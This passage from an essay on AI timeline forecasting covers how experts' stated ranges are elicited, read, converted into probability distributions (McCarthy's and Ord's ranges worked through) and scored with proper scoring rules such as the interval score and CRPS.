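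In the third format, respondents do not name a range. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked people to forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh or Washington, DC, one month later. People spread 100% among bins that covered all possible answers. The researchers then calculated a 90% range by starting from the most probable bin and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

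| Format | Respondents | Coverage | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question for a range, cited by Mandelkern | Not specified | 80% | 39% |
| Low and high ends separately, same study | Not specified | 80% | 57% |
| Studies of the four-step method, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | 79 experts | 80% | 68% |
| One question for a range, Pittsburgh, Haran and colleagues | 103 residents | 90% | 74% |
| Low and high ends separately, Pittsburgh | Same 103 residents | 90% | 74% |
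| Bins, Pittsburgh | Same 103 residents | 90% | 88% |
| One question for a range, Washington | 24 online workers | 90% | 29% |
| Bins, Washington | 92 online workers | 90% | 74% |

Splitting the question helped in one of these studies and made no difference in Pittsburgh. The four-step method did better than the same procedure with a fixed coverage, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain (standardised difference 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18). The bins look best, although the large difference in Washington depends on only 24 people who gave a plain range. The midpoints of people's ranges were no closer to the true temperature with bins than without them.

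Two later papers cast doubt on these gains. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the four-step method's rule that people should give the two ends before their best guess. The rule is meant to keep people from anchoring on their best guess and setting the ends too close to it. In three online experiments with 550 people, half gave the best guess first and half gave it last. The order made no difference to the width of the ranges or to how often they contained the truth. Once converted to 80% coverage, the ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. Giving the ends first significantly improved the best guesses in only one of nine tests.

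This null result concerns only the order of the questions, so it leaves open whether it helps to ask for each end of the range separately or to let people choose their own coverage. The procedure also proved harder than it looks. Mandel and colleagues had to drop more than a third of the otherwise eligible participants because too many of their answers were missing or incoherent, such as a best guess outside the person's own range.

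Hu and Simmons (2023) raise a more serious challenge to the bins in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* They point out that a person who sees a row of empty boxes may feel obliged to put something in most of them, including those for outcomes the person considers impossible. The calculated range would then widen without any change in what the person believes. To test this, they first asked participants for a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score. They then randomly assigned some participants to fill in bins, and afterwards measured everyone's confidence in the original prediction in the same way, with a rating, a probability and, in one study, a bet.

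In ten preregistered studies by Hu and Simmons, filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect, whereas a cure for overconfidence should have made them less confident. The result surprised Hu and Simmons, who think that allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to replicate an earlier finding by Haran and colleagues that people who have used bins go on to give wider ordinary ranges. In the study with the bet, the width of a person's 90% range was almost no help in predicting whether that person would bet on the prediction.

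The higher hit rates from bins are useful to anyone who wants to score a forecast, whatever the respondent's thought process. But if the bins cause some of the widening, the result will depend on how the researcher draws them. In the Washington experiment, how Haran and colleagues divided the temperature scale significantly changed the width of the ranges, though not the hit rates. Temperatures have familiar limits, but a researcher who asks about transformative AI has to decide whether the last bin should be "after 2100", "after 2500" or "never", and respondents may well take the choice as a hint.

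### How listeners read the words

Experts often use a word such as "likely" instead of a number to say how probable a range is, as the IPCC does with its seven terms. Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the authors had in mind, then repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, so they understood "very likely" as less probable than it was meant to be. Putting the numbers beside the words in the sentence brought readers closer to the official meaning, and helped much more than letting them look the numbers up in a table.

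Words such as "likely" may be unnecessary when a forecast gives a numeric range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive. Some read "likely", some read "likely" with "60% to 90%" beside it, and some read only the numbers. Numbers alone worked as well as words with numbers, and both worked better than words alone. The 60% to 90% range comes from NATO's official scale. The IPCC sets different limits for "likely", so a reader who sees only the word would need to know which scale the author is using.

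Forecasters tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, though their audiences prefer numbers. Words are easier to produce, and Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that experts may also like them because they are harder to check. That difficulty could be part of their appeal to someone forecasting AI.

Words can also mislead a reader who gets the probability right. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people to compare "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small possibility". In an experiment with 481 UK residents, participants took both phrases to mean around 20%, but 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". The participants also saw a graph of projected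 sea-level rise and picked a value that fitted the phrase. For "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

Other experiments in the series found that readers thought there was less scientific consensus behind a projection described as "unlikely" and, in some cases, weaker evidence. A plain "10–33%" worked about as well as the positive phrase. In one experiment, the wording had no effect on how concerned readers were, and its effect on perceived consensus was weaker when the projections exceeded readers' own expectations.

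Toby Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029. Reporting this as "transformative AI is unlikely before 2029" follows the IPCC's recommended language, but some readers may conclude that the experts disagree or that the early date is a fringe idea. Writing "there is a 10% chance by 2029" avoids both problems and is no longer.

### How listeners read the width

A range of 1.1 to 6.4°C contains every value between 2.2 and 5.4°C, so it is at least as likely to be right. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, found that many people don't recognize this. In five experiments with 923 people, participants compared a wide and a narrow forecast from two teams of climate scientists. When asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most chose the narrow one, which is reasonable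 because it gives a more definite picture of what will happen. Other participants were asked which forecast was more certain to be *correct*. Only about 40% of them chose the wide one, and about a quarter chose the narrow one.

The researchers explained that temperatures would rise by different amounts in different countries, but this did not make the wide range easier to accept. Participants also thought the narrow forecast reflected more expertise. In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read explanations of both ways of thinking about width and rated how natural and logical each was. On average they preferred the view that a wide range is a sign of uncertainty, but only by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

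An AI expert who honestly gives a very wide range is likely to seem less knowledgeable than a colleague who gives a narrow one, and will not get much credit for being more likely to be right. This may be partly why Ord has to argue for wide ranges at such length.

Stating the coverage seems to help a good deal. Løhre and colleagues cite a study in which most people judged a wide interval with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving two intervals, a narrow one for readers who want information and a wide one for readers who want safety, though this complicates the message. An AI forecaster could give a 50% range and an 80% range.

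### Guessing a coverage that the expert did not give

When someone gives an ordinary range in conversation, such as "ten to twenty years", the best single guess from these experiments is that it has about a 50% chance of containing the true value. In the casual-conversation study, 55% of ranges were correct, or 46% excluding answers that could not be wrong. About 60% may better represent what the expert believes, since people expected about six of their ten ranges to be correct. Both 50% and 60% are well below the 80% or 90% that a reader used to published forecasts might assume.

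The evidence behind this guess is fairly thin, because most of it comes from students and online volunteers who answered short questions that could usually be checked in a reference book or within weeks. The closest match to AI forecasting is the work of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who studied practising scientists, but those scientists were predicting quantities that people had measured many times before. No one in these experiments was asked for the date of something that has never happened.

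McCarthy's range is a poor fit for the 50% rule. With half of the probability inside the range and a quarter on each side, he would have believed in 1972 that there was a one in four chance of human-level AI by 1977. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the field still needed at least one stroke of genius. His "five to five hundred years" looks more like the coarsest scale in the Chicago study, which was meant for students who knew nothing about the topic. Students used that scale for 16% of their answers and were always right. A coverage well above 50% therefore seems more plausible, but the experiments can't establish whether it should be 80% or 99%. Anyone who scores his forecast should try several coverages and report how much the result changes.

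Ord did state a coverage, but there is some reason to doubt it, since the ranges with 80% coverage in these experiments had hit rates between 39% and 68%. On the other hand, the usual explanation for narrow ranges is that speakers want to sound informative, and Ord was deliberately avoiding a narrow range. Applying a standard correction would also be a mistake. If a listener widened his range of 3 to 100 years by a factor of five around its midpoint, as the best of the Chicago students needed, it would begin about 190 years in the past. A commenter on the statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) argues that no mathematical fix for overconfident ranges works consistently because the problem is psychological.

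A better option with a living expert is to ask the last question of the four-step method: how likely is it that the true date falls inside your range? This is no longer possible with McCarthy, who died in 2011.

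## Fitting a probability distribution to a stated range

Since nobody can ask McCarthy how sure he was, anyone who wants a probability out of "between five years and five hundred years" has to add assumptions. An analyst who turns a range into a distribution makes five decisions, and it helps to make them in this order:

1. Fix the event and the date from which the years count.
2. Choose the coverage, if the expert gave none.
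3. Choose a shape for the probability inside the range.
4. Decide how much of the remaining probability falls before the early end and how much after the late end.
5. Set aside a share for "never".

For McCarthy the event is human-level AI and the count starts at the end of 1972, which makes the end of 2026 year 54.

Software can't fit a distribution to a range without a stated coverage, the probability that the true value lies inside the range. *SHELF* (Oakley, 2025), the manual for the free Sheffield Elicitation Framework package, requires pairs of a value and the probability of falling below it, with at least one probability under 40% and at least one over 60%. A range of 5 to 500 years is therefore not valid input on its own. If the analyst assumes 80% coverage with equal tails, the range becomes "10% by year 5" and "90% by year 500", and the package can fit a curve to those points.

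### Why analysts use a logarithmic scale

A normal distribution over years fits a range this wide badly. To put 90% of its probability between 5 and 500 years, it has to be centred on about 252 years, and it puts nearly 5% on arrival before McCarthy wrote his notes.

The usual remedy is a lognormal distribution. It measures distance on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 5 to 50 years is as big as the step from 50 to 500. If the tails are equal, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, so McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years has a median of √(5 × 500) = 50 years. The spread is σ = ln(500/5) / 2z, where z depends on the coverage (1.645 for 90%, 1.282 for 80%, 0.954 for 66%). At 90% coverage, σ is 1.40, so year 54 is ln(54/50) / 1.40 = 0.055 standard deviations above the median, and the probability of arrival by then is 52%.

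The logarithmic scale avoids negative times, but there are better reasons to use it. If the wait is a distance divided by a speed, and the forecaster could be wrong about each by some factor, the errors multiply. Their logarithms therefore add, and a sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Forecasters who draw their own curves also tend to draw roughly a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which Ord's Forethought essay describes as "just stretched differently", fit this pattern, because stretching a curve along years is the same as sliding it along log-years.

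AI forecasters use this method. In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI would do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. They listed the gaps between existing systems and that target, wrote an 80% interval for most of them, and fitted a lognormal to each interval. Lifland gave 1 to 48 months for closing the cost and speed gap, so the median is 6.9 months. For the length of task such a system would have to handle, he gave 1 month to 1,200 years, with a median of 10 years.

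The formula gives a median even if the expert doesn't believe in one. McCarthy, for example, never mentioned fifty years. Ord's forecast allows a check because he published more than the two ends of his range. A lognormal fitted to 3 and 100 years at 80% coverage has its median at about 17 years, in 2043, which is five years later than his own median of 2038. The same curve gives an 18% chance of arrival within five years, close to his "1 in 5".

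### The alternatives

A **uniform** distribution makes every year in the range equally likely. If McCarthy's range is certain to contain the date, this gives a 49/495, or about 10%, chance of arrival by the end of 2026. The hazard, meaning the chance of arrival in the next year given no arrival so far, is about 0.2% in 2026 and rises to 10% in the 2460s. It's hard to think of evidence about AI that would justify this rise.

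A **constant hazard** is closer to part of McCarthy's reasoning, since a stroke of genius might come in any year. However, it has only one parameter, so the analyst can't choose the coverage freely and still match both ends of the range. Under a constant hazard, the 95% quantile is always about 58 times the 5% quantile. McCarthy's ends differ by a factor of 100, which fits only if the coverage is about 93%. The hazard is then 0.68% a year, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 is 31%. His other possibility, that "many successive discoveries have to be made", would mean several such waits in a row. Their total follows a gamma distribution, whose hazard starts low and rises.

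A **changing hazard** can also fall. Under the lognormal with 90% coverage, McCarthy's hazard peaks at about 1.7% a year in the early 1980s, then falls to 1.1% by 2026 and 0.5% two centuries after he wrote. A falling hazard makes sense if a long wait is evidence that the problem is hard. Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest version of this idea: after *n* failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956, when the field began, counts as a trial, the rule would have given a 76% chance in 1972 of success by the end of 2026.

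That is probably far too high. Epoch AI's review of published timelines describes a more careful version by Tom Davidson, who rejects the rule's assumption that the first trial has an even chance of success. His model gives a 20% probability by 2100. The review also covers a model based on past economic transformations, in which a fat-tailed Pareto distribution gives a much longer expected wait than a constant hazard.

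**Maximum entropy** fitting takes the distribution that matches the stated quantiles and adds as little information as possible beyond them. Roger Cooke's "classical model" for combining expert judgements does this by spreading the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles, as described in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix based on his courses. Someone still has to choose whether to spread it evenly over years or over log-years. According to the appendix, the analyst makes that choice because it has to be the same for every expert.

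The recipe also needs outer limits. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the standard practice of extending the range by 10% of its width on each side. Applied to McCarthy's range in years, this would start the distribution 44 years before he wrote. On a logarithmic scale, the limits become about 3 and 790 years, and any arrival after the upper limit has zero probability.

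*Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) points out that a distribution meant to express no information about a quantity generally changes form when the quantity is re-expressed. If an analyst spreads probability evenly over the number of years between McCarthy's two ends, the probability of arrival by the end of 2026 is 10%. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the number of years gives 52%, and spreading it evenly over the speed of progress, taken as one divided by the number of years, gives 92%.

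### McCarthy's range, worked through

| Shape | Coverage of 5–500 years | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 54 years (by end of 2026) | Arrival after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Uniform inside the range | 90% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Uniform inside the range | 66% | 17% | 24% | 17% |
| Constant hazard | 93% | 3% | 31% | 3% |
| Log-uniform | 100% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
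| Lognormal | 99% | 0.5% | 53% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal | 90% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Lognormal | 80% | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| Lognormal | 66% | 17% | 51% | 17% |

Switching from a uniform to a log-uniform distribution multiplies the 2026 figure by five. Lowering the lognormal's coverage of the stated range from 99% to 66% barely changes that figure, but raises the chance of arrival within five years from 0.5% to 17%. Roughly, the shape determines the middle of the distribution and the coverage determines its ends.

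The fivefold gap holds only if the range is certain to contain the date. At 66% coverage it shrinks to about twofold, because a sixth of the probability falls before year 5, whatever the distribution's shape inside the range. The lognormal figures agree so closely partly because 2026 happens to fall near the median, year 50. By the end of 2072, year 100, the lognormal gives a 69% probability of arrival at 90% coverage and 61% at 66% coverage.

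The choice between a uniform and a lognormal distribution therefore matters more for judging McCarthy's range in 2026 than how sure he was. I put little weight on the uniform, for the reason given above, but 31% and 52% both seem defensible.

### Setting aside a share for "never"

If the forecaster gives probability *q* to "never", the fitted curve describes only the remaining 1 − *q*. The date by which the overall probability reaches *p* is then the date at which the fitted curve reaches *p*/(1 − *q*). For McCarthy's range as a lognormal with 90% coverage, in years after 1972:

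| Share for "never" | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Arrival by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 50 | 301 | 52% |
| 5% | 9 | 55 | 483 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 61 | none | 47% |
| 20% | 10 | 78 | none | 42% |

The early end hardly moves, but the median shifts by 28 years at a 20% share.

These numbers assume that the expert's range was conditional on the event happening at some point. Ord's range need not have been. The last 10% of his distribution already includes "never", so an analyst could assign "never" a probability of up to 10% without moving any quantile he stated. Applying the correction above to his range would count the same doubt twice.

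Lifland and Jurkovic published forecasts from two models that assume no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no serious supply disruption, and separate "all-things-considered" forecasts that allow for such events. In April 2025, Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. The difference reflects delays as well as the chance of never arriving, so the probability of "never" can't be calculated from it.

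### When the range comes from a group

The range in "Researchers expect it in 20 to 200 years" describes how answers vary across researchers, so it is a different kind of information from McCarthy's statement, though the two look alike. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The middle 70% of answers ran from 20 to 200 years.

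That range describes disagreement about the median, not how unsure each researcher was. On the same question, the typical answer was 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, so a typical respondent's own 80% range was a good deal narrower than the spread of opinions. Conversely, if a hundred researchers all gave McCarthy's range of "5 to 500 years", their best guesses might be identical even though each of them was almost completely unsure.

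Fitting a lognormal to a spread of opinions as if one person had stated it confuses disagreement between people with one person's uncertainty. It can also hide the pattern of the disagreement. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that answers about full automation clustered near 0% and near 100%, which no single smooth curve through the middle would represent. The 95% band that earlier analyses drew around the average curve can also mislead, because it measures how precisely the survey estimated the average and is far narrower than the range of individual views.

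### Pooling several experts

The sounder way to get a group distribution is to fit a curve to each person's range and then combine the curves. Ord's mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's distributions is a linear pool, which averages the three probabilities at each date. This is equivalent to picking one of the three people at random and adopting their distribution. Ord adds that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier, so a mixture of their current views would look different.

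Other ways to pool can give very different results. For example, suppose three invented experts have medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, and each has a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, so that each one's 90% quantile is 13 times the 10% quantile.

| Pooling method | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (average of probabilities) | 2 years | 13 years | 76 years |
| Median of the three probabilities | 4 years | 13 years | 47 years |
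| Geometric mean of the odds | 4 years | 13 years | 41 years |

The mixture is much wider than any one expert's forecast. Taking the median probability at each date reproduces the middle expert's forecast, however far away the other two are. The geometric mean of the odds gives a range slightly narrower than each expert's own, even though the experts disagree by a factor of ten.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that averaging probabilities throws away information from confident forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, considers the geometric mean a good default, with exceptions, when forecasters are equally well informed, and notes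 that Ord was prominent among those who pushed back. The geometric mean also fails when respondents answer 0% or 100%, as many in the survey did. Adamczewski chose the median for its convenience, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

Epoch AI used both approaches. It took a weighted average of probabilities for forecasts from explicit models, because each model rests on different assumptions and its weight is the chance that those assumptions are right. It used the geometric mean of odds for personal judgements. The reasoning for averaging probabilities also favours Ord's mixture if Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how AI progress works, because then at most one of them is right and a compromise between them may not describe any possible world. I think that is the better reading, though they may also have different evidence.

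The analyst also chooses how to weight the experts. Cooke's model weights each expert by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives zero weight to those who score below a cut-off.

### Whose forecast is it?

The main objection to fitting a distribution this way is that the analyst supplies most of it. McCarthy gave two numbers. The analyst chose the coverage, the shape, the split between the tails and the probability of "never", but the result is still attributed to McCarthy.

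Even when an expert states probabilities, a curve fitted to them can misrepresent the expert's beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to only the last two figures. A gamma curve that takes 40 years to rise from 50% to 67% must rise quickly at the start, and this one reached 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned that it expected the curve to miss important parts of his beliefs.

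The survey analysts had a similar problem because they fitted a gamma curve, which has only two parameters, to three answers from each respondent. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Respondents entered their numbers without seeing the fitted curves.

A more flexible family of distributions doesn't remove the problem. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) recommends the shifted log-logistic distribution, which can match a low, a middle and a high quantile exactly with simple formulas. Fitted to Ord's 3, 12 and 100 years, it has a hard lower limit at about two years, so it gives no probability to transformative AI arriving before early 2028. But Ord said in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that he couldn't rule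 out its arriving within nine months, by April 2027.

The best reply to the objection is that Ord would presumably reject that curve if he saw it. In SHELF, the analyst shows the expert the fitted percentiles and probabilities and can ask, "This implies no chance before 2028. Is that what you think?" The expert then corrects the numbers or picks another shape. After a few rounds, the distribution is more meaningfully the expert's own, though some people will probably accept any smooth curve that looks roughly right.

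When an expert can't answer, the analyst can only report how much the result depends on the choices. With many respondents this dependence may be small. Adamczewski tried several families and fitting rules on the survey and found that they hardly changed the combined forecast, even where they changed individual curves a great deal. The dependence is large for McCarthy, who gave only two numbers and no probabilities. Across the shapes in the table, his range implies anything from about a 10% to a 53% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. An analyst who doesn't want to pick a shape can calculate limits that hold for every shape, but they will be even wider.

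## Scoring intervals and distributions, before and after arrival

An analyst can compare an expert's range with what happens if the range has a stated coverage or the expert has accepted a curve. John McCarthy's "five to five hundred years" had neither a stated coverage nor a curve, though he helped to found the theory of scoring. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the property that a good score needs. Six years earlier, the meteorologist Glenn Brier had looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

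### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If the number is a penalty, lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 and states a probability *p*. The outcome counts as 1 for arrival and 0 for no arrival. Brier's score is the squared gap between *p* and the outcome, so the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest at exactly 70%. If the gap isn't squared, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 100%. The unsquared penalty isn't proper, because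 the forecaster does best by exaggerating.

Improper scoring rules can reward overconfidence. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) tested several rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed with each other too closely, so the typical error was about 1.55 times their spread. Gneiting and Raftery turned the runs into bell curves and found which width, relative to the spread, scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best-scoring curves were 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the spread. Under two improper rules, which reward only the probability placed at or near the outcome, they were 0.05 and 0.02 times as wide, which is close to claiming certainty. An improper rule could push AI forecasters towards the same false precision.

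### The interval score

For a range with a known coverage, the standard proper rule is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. If the range runs from *l* to *u*, and α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside it, then

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true date misses the range).

The distance between the range and the arrival date is zero if the date falls inside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year of distance adds 10 penalty points.

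The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Moving the upper end of an 80% range one year later always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the event comes later still. The move lowers the expected penalty only if the forecaster gives the later arrival more than a 10% chance, so the best upper end is the 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10% quantile.

Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years. Suppose an invented rival gives an 80% range of 2 to 15 years on the same date, and transformative AI arrives after 20 years. Ord's range contains the arrival date, so its score is its width, 97. The rival's range is 13 years wide and misses by 5 years, so it scores 13 + 10 × 5 = 63, which is better because lower scores are better.

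A range can't be scored without a stated coverage, because the coverage sets α. If the rival had meant 2 to 15 years as a 50% range, each year of the miss would add 4 points and the score would be 33. As a 99% range, it would score 1,013. An analyst who guesses the coverage also changes which range the forecaster should have given. Someone who gave a 99% range and is scored with the 80% formula is penalized for width that the original question called for.

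### Ranges that no rule can score

Knowing the coverage still isn't enough, because many different ranges have 80% coverage. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) examines which of these ranges are elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting them honestly.

The interval score elicits an equal-tailed 80% range, which leaves 10% of the probability on each side. The shortest range with 80% coverage generally isn't elicitable, and neither is a range defined only by having 80% coverage.

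When a forecast is skewed, its equal-tailed 80% range, which leaves 10% of the probability on each side, can differ a great deal from its shortest 80% range. If a lognormal forecast has an equal-tailed 80% range of 3 to 100 years, its shortest 80% range runs from about seven weeks to 55 years. Two experts whose 80% ranges end at 55 and 100 years may therefore have the same forecast.

Brehmer and Gneiting use an example from earlier work to show why no scoring rule can elicit the shortest range. Suppose forecaster A spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the next year and the other 20% over years 2 to 5, so the shortest 80% range is 0 to 1. Forecaster B spreads the 80% over the next two years instead, so the shortest range is 0 to 2. If the two beliefs are mixed, giving B's any weight at all leaves less than 80% in the first year, and the shortest range jumps to 0 to 2. Expected scores,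 however, change smoothly with the mixture. A rule that elicited the shortest range would have to give 0 to 1 the better expected score under A's belief and 0 to 2 the better one under B's. The two expected scores would then be equal at some mixture in between, where only 0 to 2 is correct.

Their result covers broad families of distributions, but whether a proper rule exists for some narrower ones, such as mixtures of bell curves, was still an open question. A proper rule does exist for another sort of range, one whose width the analyst fixes in advance. For example, if the analyst asks for the ten-year window most likely to contain the date, a simple hit-or-miss score works. But because the analyst chose the width, it doesn't measure how unsure the forecaster is.

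An expert's "plausible range" fits none of the scoreable descriptions, so the analyst has to ask the expert for two named quantiles. These needn't be symmetric. If a forecaster gives the 5% and 70% quantiles, for example, the analyst can score each one separately by the same logic. An analyst who can't ask, as with McCarthy, must either assume which quantiles the range represents or treat it as a set of distributions, which requires a different kind of score.

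### Scores for a fuller forecast

The interval score takes no notice of where the date falls inside the range. A forecaster who also gives a median, or several ranges with different coverages, has said more, and the weighted interval score uses the extra numbers. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, described it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected a median and 11 ranges from each team. With *K* ranges,

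weighted interval score = [½ × |true date − median| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of range *k*)] / (*K* + ½).

To apply it to the two AI forecasts, fit a lognormal to each. The medians are 17.3 years for the range of 3 to 100 and 5.5 years for the range of 2 to 15. With arrival after 20 years, the wide forecast scores (½ × 2.7 + 0.1 × 97) / 1.5 = 7.4, and the narrow one (½ × 14.5 + 0.1 × 63) / 1.5 = 9.0. The wide forecast now wins, because its median was much closer. (Ord's own median was 12 years, so the fitted curve flatters him a little here.)

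As the number of ranges grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. This score takes every date *s* in turn, compares the forecast probability *F*(*s*) of arrival by then with what happened, squares the gap and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − [1 if the event has happened by *s*, otherwise 0])² d*s*.

The continuous ranked probability score is the Brier score for the question "has transformative AI arrived yet?", summed over all dates. It is measured in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date it equals the size of the error. The wide curve scores 7.3 years and the narrow one 10.3.

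The logarithmic score is −ln *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is the forecast's probability density at the date when the event happened. At year 20 the wide curve has a density of 1.45% per year and the narrow one 0.65%, so the scores are 4.2 and 5.0. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, an interpretation that Gneiting and Raftery credit to I. J. Good. The Bayes factor is the number by which the outcome should multiply a listener's odds between the two forecasts. Arrival in year 20 favours the wide forecast by 1.45/0.65, or about 2.2 to 1.

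The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to any forecast that assigned no probability to what happened. The shifted log-logistic curve fitted to Ord's quantiles, for example, puts no probability before early 2028, so it would receive that penalty if transformative AI arrived in 2027. The organisers of a US influenza forecasting contest avoided infinite penalties by capping them at 10, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap makes the score improper.

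Bracher and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score can rank forecasts differently. One of their forecasts has a mean of 60 cases and a wide spread, and the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. Lower scores are better on both measures. If 190 cases occur, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69), because its fatter tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9), because its numbers were closer. If the cases were patients needing hospital beds, the second forecast would have led to better preparation. Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's view that the logarithmic score may suit questions about which theory is right, while a score that measures distance makes sense for many decisions.

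### Years or logarithms

Measured in years, the rival's narrow range scored better than Ord's, 63 to 97. Taking logarithms first reverses the ranking. The width of Ord's range becomes ln(100/3) = 3.5, which is also its score. The rival's range has a width of ln(15/2) = 2.0 and misses by ln(20/15) = 0.29, so it scores 2.0 + 10 × 0.29 = 4.9.

The interval score is proper whether it is calculated in years or in log-years. An equal-tailed range in years is still equal-tailed in log-years, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that the score stays proper when years are replaced by any increasing function of them. Up to a constant, the version in plain years is the only one in this family that treats early and late misses alike and doesn't change when every date moves by the same amount. Preferring it for that reason means accepting that confusing 2030 with 2035 is exactly as bad as confusing 2090 with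 2095.

The table gives the scores for arrival after 20 years. The last column shows the wait after which the wide forecast scores better than the narrow one.

| Score | 3 to 100 years | 2 to 15 years | Wide forecast overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score, years | 97 | 63 | 23 years |
| Interval score, logarithms | 3.5 | 4.9 | 17 years |
| Weighted interval score, years | 7.4 | 9.0 | 17 years |
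| Weighted interval score, logarithms | 0.28 | 0.76 | 11 years |
| CRPS, years | 7.3 | 10.3 | 16 years |
| CRPS, logarithms | 0.33 | 0.88 | 11 years |
| Logarithmic score | 4.2 | 5.0 | 13 years |

The choice of scale changes which forecast scores better only if AI arrives in years 17 to 23 under the interval score, or in years 11 to 16 under the CRPS. Under every score in the table, the narrow forecast does better if AI arrives in year 8, and the wide one if it arrives in year 30.

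The logarithmic score needs only one row because switching from years to log-years multiplies both forecasts' densities at the actual date by the same number, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. This is an advantage over the other scores, but the logarithmic score doesn't account for how near a miss was.

Taking logarithms also requires choosing a starting date. If counting starts in 2026, the wide range scores better, at 3.5 against 4.9. If it starts in 1956, when the field of AI began, the wide range becomes 73 to 170 years, the narrow range becomes 72 to 85 years, and arrival comes in year 90. The narrow range then scores better again, at 0.74 against 0.85. Counting from the date of the forecast seems more natural, since the forecaster was asked about the wait from that date. But an analyst who compares forecasts made in different years has to pick one starting date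 for all of them or accept that the same calendar error will add different amounts to different people's scores.

### Weighting the dates that matter

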